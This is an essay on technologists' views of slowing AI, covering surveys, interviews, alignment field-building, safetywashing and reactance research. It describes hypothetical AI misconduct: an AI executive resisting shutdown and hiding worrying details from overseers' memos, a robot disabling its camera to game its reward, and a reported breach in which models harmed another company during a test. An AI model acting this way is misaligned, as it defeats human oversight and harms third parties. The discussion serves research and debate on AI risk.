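*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer and colleagues, 2012) used online questionnaires to compare nearly 12,000 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives. Libertarians valued individual liberty more than the other groups did, and gave less weight to every other moral principle in the study. They were also less emotional in their thinking and felt less closely tied to other people. Such a person might object to a compulsory pause in AI development mainly because it is compulsory. However, the participants had chosen to take part, and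 most founders in the 2017 survey weren't libertarians, so the study probably describes only a minority of technologists.

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey studied a much richer group in *A Class for Itself?* (2021), analysing the tweets and charity websites of the 100 richest people in technology. Their language put more emphasis on rewarding talent and effort than that of other American Twitter users. They often promised to make the world a better place, but so did other extremely rich people. A billionaire's public statements are also weak evidence of private belief, especially if an assistant wrote them.

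The politics of prominent founders have changed a great deal since 2017. Andreessen and his partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, and Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on that year's election. But the choices of a few billionaires are weak evidence of what the heads of 100-person companies think, and employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company still gave far more to Kamala Harris than to Trump.

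Some founders may have changed parties without changing their minds about regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz complained about Democratic policy on AI and cryptocurrency, as one would expect if they had always disliked regulation and now faced more of it. But they also objected to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, so any support they had for redistribution was limited.

The industry has since divided over AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The general hostility to regulation that Broockman and colleagues found doesn't predict which side a particular founder will take.

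The survey questions covered taxis, unions and prices, but not technology that might escape human control. The answers suggest that many founders will distrust government licensing of AI models. They are much weaker evidence of how founders would respond if a lab chose to spend more on alignment, which doesn't require a regulator.

### What AI researchers feared in 2024

AI researchers are a different group, and most of those surveyed work at universities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They collected the answers in June and July 2024.

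Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 government survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who saw an even balance, so it is not the share who expect AI to do more good than harm.

Researchers and the British public agreed more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

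O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, accounted for only 3%. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and lost jobs at 7%.

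The 3% partly depends on how the answers were categorized. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, at 4%, and there were other small categories for advanced AI, unspecified worries about safety, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, but one answer could belong to as many as three categories, so the true share is somewhere between 4% and 12%. A fair comparison would also combine the four categories of bad use (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use), which appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers. Even at 12%, fewer researchers worried about losing control of AI than about what people would do with it.

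Technologists' worries affect which kinds of restraint they are likely to support. A researcher who worries most about fake news has a reason to want rules on how companies deploy AI, but no obvious reason to want a limit on training runs. She may fully agree with an advocate of slowing AI that the technology is dangerous and still not support slowing it.

The researchers also had to say whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though the survey didn't define it. About half agreed, and a quarter disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype as their chief worry.

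Researchers who expect powerful AI are more likely than others both to fear it and to want it soon. The survey doesn't show that the expectation causes either attitude. But if it does, convincing people that AI will soon transform the world could produce accelerationists as well as supporters of restraint. Knowing the safety arguments may make a difference. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, those least familiar with these arguments were also the least concerned.

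Asking people for their chief worry also doesn't show how many have both strong hopes and strong fears. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by the risks and benefits they perceived. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive about AI, and about 10% were sceptical. Many AI scientists therefore accept that AI carries serious risks. An advocate may have to persuade them that restraint would preserve the benefits they hope for.

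### A chief worry and a probability of extinction

Results from AI Impacts, Grace's research group, sound far more alarming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%.

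Half of researchers see at least a 5% chance of such a disaster, but only 3% name existential risk as their chief worry. A researcher could easily give both answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will someday destroy humanity and a 90% chance that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. She may still name the fake videos as her chief worry, because they are likely and close at hand.

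That 5% would still matter a great deal to a decision about delay. If a year of safety research removed a tenth of the risk, the chance of extinction would fall by half a percentage point. That is more than the 0.37-point reduction needed for a year's delay to break even, assuming that AI would prevent half of all deaths and that future people are given no weight. So a researcher whose main worry isn't extinction could still have good reason, by her own estimate, to support a delay.

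People can be optimistic about AI in general and still give a high estimate of extinction risk. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many of the 87% in the London survey might have done the same.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts question that asks researchers to forecast extinction. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

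AI Impacts' results support part of this criticism. It gave some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10%, although a disaster with one specified cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. Wording also had a large effect on forecasts of progress. The researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. The 5% figure is better evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously than of how likely extinction is.

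Open-ended questions have different faults. The answers reflect what first comes to mind, which depends on the news, and they leave out fears that respondents rank second. In the summer of 2024, with elections in many countries, misinformation would have come to mind easily.

### Whether researchers want to slow down

Survey questions about researchers' fears don't measure whether they want to slow AI. AI Impacts came closer to measuring this when it asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose a faster one. Only 5% wanted progress to be much slower, while 16% wanted it much faster.

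The question didn't mention laws, China or who would do the slowing, so we can't tell from it how many would have supported a particular policy. Still, AI researchers in 2023 were clearly not united against slower progress. Safety research, the mildest form of restraint, had much more support. About 70% wanted society to prioritize it more than it did, roughly twice the share who wanted a slower pace.

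O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the 475 members who replied to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence of wide support for caution, because few people would argue for an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and the wording left each member to decide what was acceptable.

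Researchers also support some specific rules. In the London survey, two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. More than 65% wanted limits on companies' use of publicly available text and images for training, and only a quarter would let companies use anything they could find. Industry and university researchers gave much the same answers on training data.

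For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American experts, mostly people who had taken part in AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Yet a majority of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The founders of 2017 would probably have answered differently, which is a good reason not to treat technologists as having a single opinion of regulation.

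The public is much more eager than technologists to slow AI. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people fear that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can control it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes wide gaps between experts and the public over employment, the economy and health care.

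When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. This figure isn't comparable to the 7% of researchers who named jobs in the London survey, because Anthropic's respondents could report several fears and the researchers had to pick one. Nearly half of the Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, a hope they share with the accelerationists.

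### What staff at a frontier lab expect

Few surveys separate frontier lab staff from other industry researchers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

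The two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment in general. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and have similar ideas about how it affects the job market.

According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, the team put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth in US output that those answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Neither group forecast these numbers directly, and a different model would have produced different ones.

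The comparison is imperfect because the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the team left those answers out. If the share for the Nobel question was in that range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said yes, and the gap would be slightly larger than published.

The survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what will happen to jobs, so it can't show whether staff wanted to slow down. High expectations could make them more or less willing to do so. Someone who expects 17% growth has more to lose from a delay than someone who expects 5%, but also more to fear from going fast if she thinks nobody has solved alignment.

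These results also complicate an idea that O'Donovan and colleagues draw from the sociology of science, that people closer to a technology are less certain about it. Their survey shows that researchers have many different worries, but it didn't compare researchers by how closely they worked with the most advanced systems. Anthropic's staff work with those systems every day, and they strongly expect rapid progress. As with the computer science students, selection could explain this, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

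### Who answered, and how long ago

Most people invited to take these surveys did not complete them. About 16% of the founders replied to Broockman and colleagues, about 15% of researchers to AI Impacts, and 8% of scientists to Bao and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the share of people who started their questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4.3% of the 99,516 they had invited.

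A low response rate makes some findings less reliable than others. If researchers whose chief worry is existential risk were only half as likely as others to answer the London survey, their true share would be about 7% instead of 3%, which is still small. If those who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits were also half as likely to answer, their true share would be 17% instead of 9%. The AI Impacts result on the pace of progress is much more sensitive to who replied. If people who wanted slower progress were just a tenth less likely to reply than those who wanted it faster, the two groups would really be the same size.

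These surveys cover some groups poorly. Only 23% of the London respondents worked in industry or government, and frontier labs employ a small fraction of the people who publish papers on AI. The questionnaire was in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of Chinese researchers, whose cooperation any international slowdown would need. Founders whose companies had closed seldom answered Broockman and colleagues' survey. Ordinary software engineers, the largest group of technologists, don't appear as a separate group in any of these surveys.

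The age of the answers matters more for questions about AI than for questions about values. In the survey of the academic society, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and events since then may have changed many minds. Park notes that even between August and September 2026, the share of Americans who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Sampling error alone cannot explain a change that large.

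Nearly all the surveys of researchers also took place before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. By September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people who build AI or use it heavily feared it could severely damage or even destroy humanity. This is journalism, and "many" could mean almost any number, but it is a good reason not to use the 3% from 2024 as a measure of what researchers fear now.

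Broockman and colleagues expect basic political values to last through adulthood, so the founders' distrust of regulation has probably changed less. But a founder who distrusts regulators as much as she did in 2017 could still support restraint if she concludes that AI has become dangerous enough to need regulation.

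## What AI researchers say in interviews, and what draws them to alignment work

Surveys leave people little room to explain their answers. In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers to hear their reasons. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

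*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, which Gates arranged by cold email. In the email, Gates asked how researchers saw AI and its future but didn't mention AI safety, so nobody could accept or refuse because of that subject. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. The interviewees had a median age of 30. Of these, 38 were doctoral students and only four worked in China.

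### An AI chief executive that resists being switched off

Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers can't yet turn everything a person wants into a mathematical goal, so the AI may pursue something slightly different from what its owner intended. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail in this way and that such failures are dangerous.

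The next argument was about instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with another goal. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so an AI that notices its plans fail when someone shuts it down has a reason to prevent a shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. If people must approve its plans after reading a one-page memo, it also has a reason to leave out of the memo whatever might worry them.

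Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. Fifty-five also accepted the second argument, and 36 never did. Many of these researchers, like AI Impacts' forecasters, had no settled opinion. At some point 58 rejected the first argument, so at least 18 both accepted and rejected it within the hour. Thirty said at some point that AI able to do every human job would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would.

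Most interviewees had heard of AI safety (76%), but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people who had not heard of alignment before accepted the first argument. Specialists in computer vision were more sceptical than those in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. Reinforcement learning specialists often see programs raise the score in unintended ways, which may explain the difference. But each group had only 19 members, so the difference may also be due to chance.

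### What the 51% measures

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to do something new in their work.

Among those who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Respondents weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, so some sceptics may have been persuaded later, while others may have thought of better objections or just remembered an interesting conversation.

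People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, and some may have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked. In April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, Google announced the language model PaLM and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. Either could have changed a researcher's view of AI. Gates could have separated these causes with a control group, for instance by interviewing a random half of the volunteers about another subject and asking everyone the same questions about AI before and afterwards. Without one, the 51% shows that many researchers thought the conversation had mattered to them, but not how much it changed their beliefs.

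Gates also asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment, and 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share of all interviewees who were interested is probably below 24%. It would be 13% if none of the people who weren't asked were interested.

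Researchers who accepted the alignment argument seemed no more interested in working on alignment than those who didn't. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. The few sceptics who were asked about alignment research were probably the most open-minded ones, which could hide a real difference. About two-thirds of the researchers who accepted the argument didn't want to work on the problem. Some said it wasn't theirs to solve, and others wanted to see examples in existing systems first.

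### Doubts about the danger

The researchers who rejected Gates's arguments often expected engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI. They thought developers would test a system before releasing it, keep people in charge of it and avoid giving it a goal that could lead to disaster. Some pointed out that humans don't do exactly what their employers want either. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control.

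The Hugging Face breach weakens the argument from testing, because the models harmed another company during a test. They were also pursuing their goal in a way nobody wanted. The breach doesn't refute the broader claim that engineers will fix such faults as they appear, because everyone survived this one and OpenAI could learn from it. The dispute is over whether anyone would have the chance to learn from a similar fault in a more capable system.

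For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 sceptics within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. About half worked with AI in some way. He recruited only people who thought the risk of extinction from AI implausible or overrated, and he didn't count how often each argument came up. Several thought AI lacked something essential to intelligence. Others argued that humanity is powerful because millions of people cooperate, so a single machine could never defeat it, however clever it was.

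Some of these objections are now out of date. One person had seen no evidence that AI could take charge of improving itself, but Claude now does a large share of Anthropic's coding, which is partial evidence that it could. Another sceptic wanted to hear about AI systems that had already gone wrong, and advocates can now describe several. The argument about human cooperation is harder to test, but large teams of AI agents make it less reassuring than it was in 2022.

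### Agreeing with the worry but not the pause

Gates's interviews contain little about what people thought of the proposed remedies, because policy came up in only 28 of them. Eleven interviewees said policymakers didn't know enough about AI, and five wanted regulation that wouldn't slow research.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the views of early signatories to the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

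They signed mainly to get attention from developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to examine OpenAI's training data and methods, but he didn't want the company to stop its work. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that didn't restrict research. James Koppel, a software researcher, took a much stricter view and would give up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

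Several researchers objected to AI companies' engineering standards. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called developing systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Barto said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just put one up and let the public try it.

This argument appeals to pride in building. The signatories who made it were experienced technologists, and everyone who replied was excited about some part of the field. But all of them had already chosen to sign, so the interviews show how supporters of restraint explain themselves. An engineer who thinks present methods are good enough might find the same argument insulting.

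One of Trötzmüller's sceptics had the opposite complaint, that the proposed remedy was too mild, and asked why people who expected AI to cause a catastrophe weren't calling for a total ban. Advocates who ask for something small to avoid frightening people may therefore lose some listeners, who conclude that the danger must be small too.

### Distrust of the messengers

Some sceptics dislike the people who warn about AI. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought the AI safety community resembled a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another called AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech", because it implies that their daily work is the most important thing in history. A third was suspicious of AI researchers who asked a charitable movement to pay for AI research.

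Academics were also suspicious. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the suspicion to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics thought alignment was "very fringe" until quite recently.

People who lack the time to check an argument have to judge its source. It's reasonable for them to trust a small, close-knit group less than many people who reached the same conclusion separately, though an argument can be sound even if the person making it has a financial interest or strange friends. One sceptic suspected that nobody outside effective altruism came to fear AI independently. The 30 researchers who accepted Gates's argument without having heard of alignment are weak evidence against that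 suspicion. They didn't belong to a group that expected them to agree, but they did get the argument from Gates.

Before he co-founded the AI testing organization Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Germany, where he talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them also doctoral students. He published his lessons in 2022. The academics took him less seriously when he began with human extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing inside a model or controlling it. He also did better when he explained why some people worked on AI safety than when he tried to convert his listeners, and they took papers more seriously than blog posts.

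Hobbhahn's advice from experience is useful, but he didn't assign his approaches at random. He thought the conversations had become easier over the years partly because he had become better at them and partly because AI had improved. Gates and Collin Burns were more systematic in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), for which they had researchers rate a set of introductory texts.

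Seniority is a poor guide to who will listen, because the evidence is mixed. Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had met only a handful of professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* also found more sympathy for alignment research among people with five years' experience or less. Yet in Gates's interviews, the researchers who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indices, a measure of how often other scientists cite a person's work.

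Even the academics who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they worked on. A doctoral student has to publish, and moving into an unfamiliar field puts that at risk. Many preferred to describe their existing topic as AI safety. He had more success when he suggested a project close to what they already knew.

### How alignment became ordinary research

By then, AI safety researchers had spent years turning alignment into a subject that engineers could take up in this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues in 2016, used the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or switch off its own camera if its reward depended on seeing no mess. The paper listed five such problems and suggested experiments on each, which readers could begin without having an opinion on superintelligence.

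In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind showed how to train an AI from human feedback. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the AI is trained to behave that way. With about 900 choices, Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. When OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

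Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers the pleasure of scientific discovery. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer and described itself as the bridge. Interpretability lets people who find minds fascinating, as many of those around Grace did, study them without trying to build a more powerful one.

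The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name may suit technologists better, since malicious use was the most common main worry in the London survey. But the institute's job also became narrower, so the substance changed along with the word, as it did with "pacing". Alignment remained part of the institute's work, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

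### A growing field with few openings

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2022, the same analyst estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year.

These numbers are rough. The analyst looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess. He excluded researchers who split their time between safety and other work. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising as the analyst found people he had missed, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, which would put the technical workforce at 900 to 1,200. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) writes that everyone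 working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Another reader thought that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At 35% a year, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would fall by about two-fifths in five years, even though the safety field is growing quickly.

The main route into alignment work is a fellowship, in which a newcomer does research for a few months under an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 received offers. Applicants could choose more than one kind of research. 76% chose empirical work, which mostly means experiments on AI models, while 31% chose theory and 20% chose policy and strategy.

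MATS reports that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organization or research team in the field. Many of them would probably have found such work anyway, since the programme selects a few capable people from many applicants who already want it. When MATS surveyed 123 former fellows in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better research skills (32 mentions), a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24). The more successful fellows were probably more likely to respond, as MATS warns.

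A lack of enthusiasm no longer seems to limit the field, but organizations are short of senior people who can supervise newcomers. Fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If the technical workforce of 600 grows by 21%, it will add about 125 jobs, or 250 if the workforce is actually twice as large. Some fellows will go into policy, and some will attend more than one programme, but many will not find the jobs they want.

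The popularity of experiments fits the idea that presenting alignment as engineering attracts engineers, but doesn't prove it, because the applicants had already decided to work on safety. The field also grew fastest after 2020, when AI was improving quickly and labs were hiring, so fear, money and interest in the technology could all have contributed to that growth.

### When safety research makes a better product

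The engineering approach may also draw people to the wrong problems. People prefer an assistant that understands them and gets things right, so training an AI to please them can be hard to distinguish from making it more capable. An alignment technique made ChatGPT easier to use, and ChatGPT's success intensified the race that many alignment researchers fear.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Several of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score for each model. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means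 they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
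| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The first four tests in the table therefore add little to a capability test, and a lab could raise its scores on them by training a larger model. The last two measure behaviour that got worse as models became more capable, so people who wanted to improve safety beyond what ordinary progress would bring had more reason to work on those.

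Another possible explanation for the correlations is that the labs that build the most capable models also do the most alignment training, which would raise both scores. To test this, Ren and colleagues looked at base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The correlation was still 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so alignment training can't explain most of it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones might give different results.

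The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts. Researchers can use it to compare two ways of training the same model, but it can mislead when they compare different models. Across language models, it correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, so a developer that reports a better Brier score than a rival's may only have a more accurate model.

Defenders of practical safety work reply that a technique does no good unless developers use it, and that developers are most likely to use one that has no drawbacks for them or improves the product. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics similarly argued that money for alignment helps only if it influences the few organizations that build the leading models, the people who join them or the regulators. In 2023, Christiano defended training from human feedback partly by arguing that researchers need basic methods in place before they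 can work productively on harder problems. He also thought that withholding it would have delayed progress only temporarily and made later advances more abrupt.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks research counts as safety work only if companies have no use for it. It doesn't answer Ren and colleagues' main complaint, which is about work that companies would have done anyway. A lab will work on making answers accurate without prompting from the safety field, but it has less reason to look for deception that users never notice. Research adds most to safety when a lab would adopt it but wouldn't have produced it on its own, and researchers can consider both conditions when choosing a project.

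Adoption can also increase the total risk. Suppose a technique halves the chance that each use of a model causes serious harm, but also makes the model more attractive, so people use it three times as often. Expected harm then rises by 50%. Whether this happens depends partly on how fast the lab expands, and an engineer working on alignment may never have a say in that.

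## Experiments on why people resist calls for restraint

The researchers Gates interviewed gave reasons for doubting the danger or disliking the remedy, but people don't always know what shaped their opinions. Experiments that compare responses to different versions of a message can better identify the causes. The main ones concern climate change, health and party politics. None tested a call to slow AI and few sampled engineers, so anything they imply about technologists is a prediction.

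*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three motives for resisting a message: a threat to one's freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about being deceived. An engineer told she should pause her work could have all three.

### Commands and the freedom to choose

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. According to the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, he assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they often feel driven to restore a freedom when something threatens or removes it. When a message forbids something, they may do it anyway, argue against the message or think worse of whoever sent it. They can react this way even if they never much wanted that freedom.

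For almost 40 years, researchers mostly inferred reactance from what people did. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen offered a direct measure in 2005. They gave students messages about flossing or heavy drinking, some in forceful language, then recorded the students' anger and their thoughts against the message. A model that treated anger and counter-argument as two parts of a single reaction fitted the data best. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that a later meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this model.

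Researchers now often measure reactance with short questionnaires. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, viewers rated whether the video "tried to make a decision for me", whether it irritated or angered them, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly negative. Such questionnaires don't measure whether the negative thoughts were correct, so a viewer who is annoyed by a real mistake in the video gets a high score for reactance.

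Commanding language provokes people. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance. At that correlation, a randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would report more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of a gentler version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Stressing what people would gain rather than lose had almost no effect on reactance.

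The effect on persuasion is probably much smaller. In the same meta-analysis, forceful language correlated with anger at 0.21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23. If forceful language affected persuasion only by making people angry, the two would correlate at about −0.05, and the gentler message would be more persuasive in only about 53% of the same comparisons. Even this could overstate the effect, since some people get angry at a message because they already disagree with it.

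*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found widely varying results. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the 2025 analysis found only a weak link between reactance and persuasion. Messages with "must" or "have to" seemed more threatening than those with "could" or "consider", but adding more threatening features didn't reliably strengthen the reaction. There was also tentative evidence that reactance harms persuasion more among men, which would matter in a mostly male industry.

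A popular way to avoid reactance is to tell people that they are free to refuse. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments that compared requests, such as for spare change for the bus, with and without this reminder. On average, the reminder raised compliance by 0.44 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero, so it is unclear whether the technique works.

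Giving a reason is a more promising way to reduce resentment. *Don't touch that dial* describes an experiment on changes to smart thermostat settings. People who learned the reason for a change scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower on negative thoughts than those who didn't, and about 0.3 lower on anger.

People also seem to resist a restriction most while they think they might still stop it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people who believed a restriction was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and cared less about the freedom they would lose. When the restriction was uncertain, people viewed it less favourably and cared more about that freedom. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, argue that resistance to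 policies such as car bans fades once the policies are in force. Their evidence, which Boehm summarizes in *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, comes from surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629. Before a policy starts, people tend to think about what they will lose personally, and reminding them of what society will gain can reduce their resistance.

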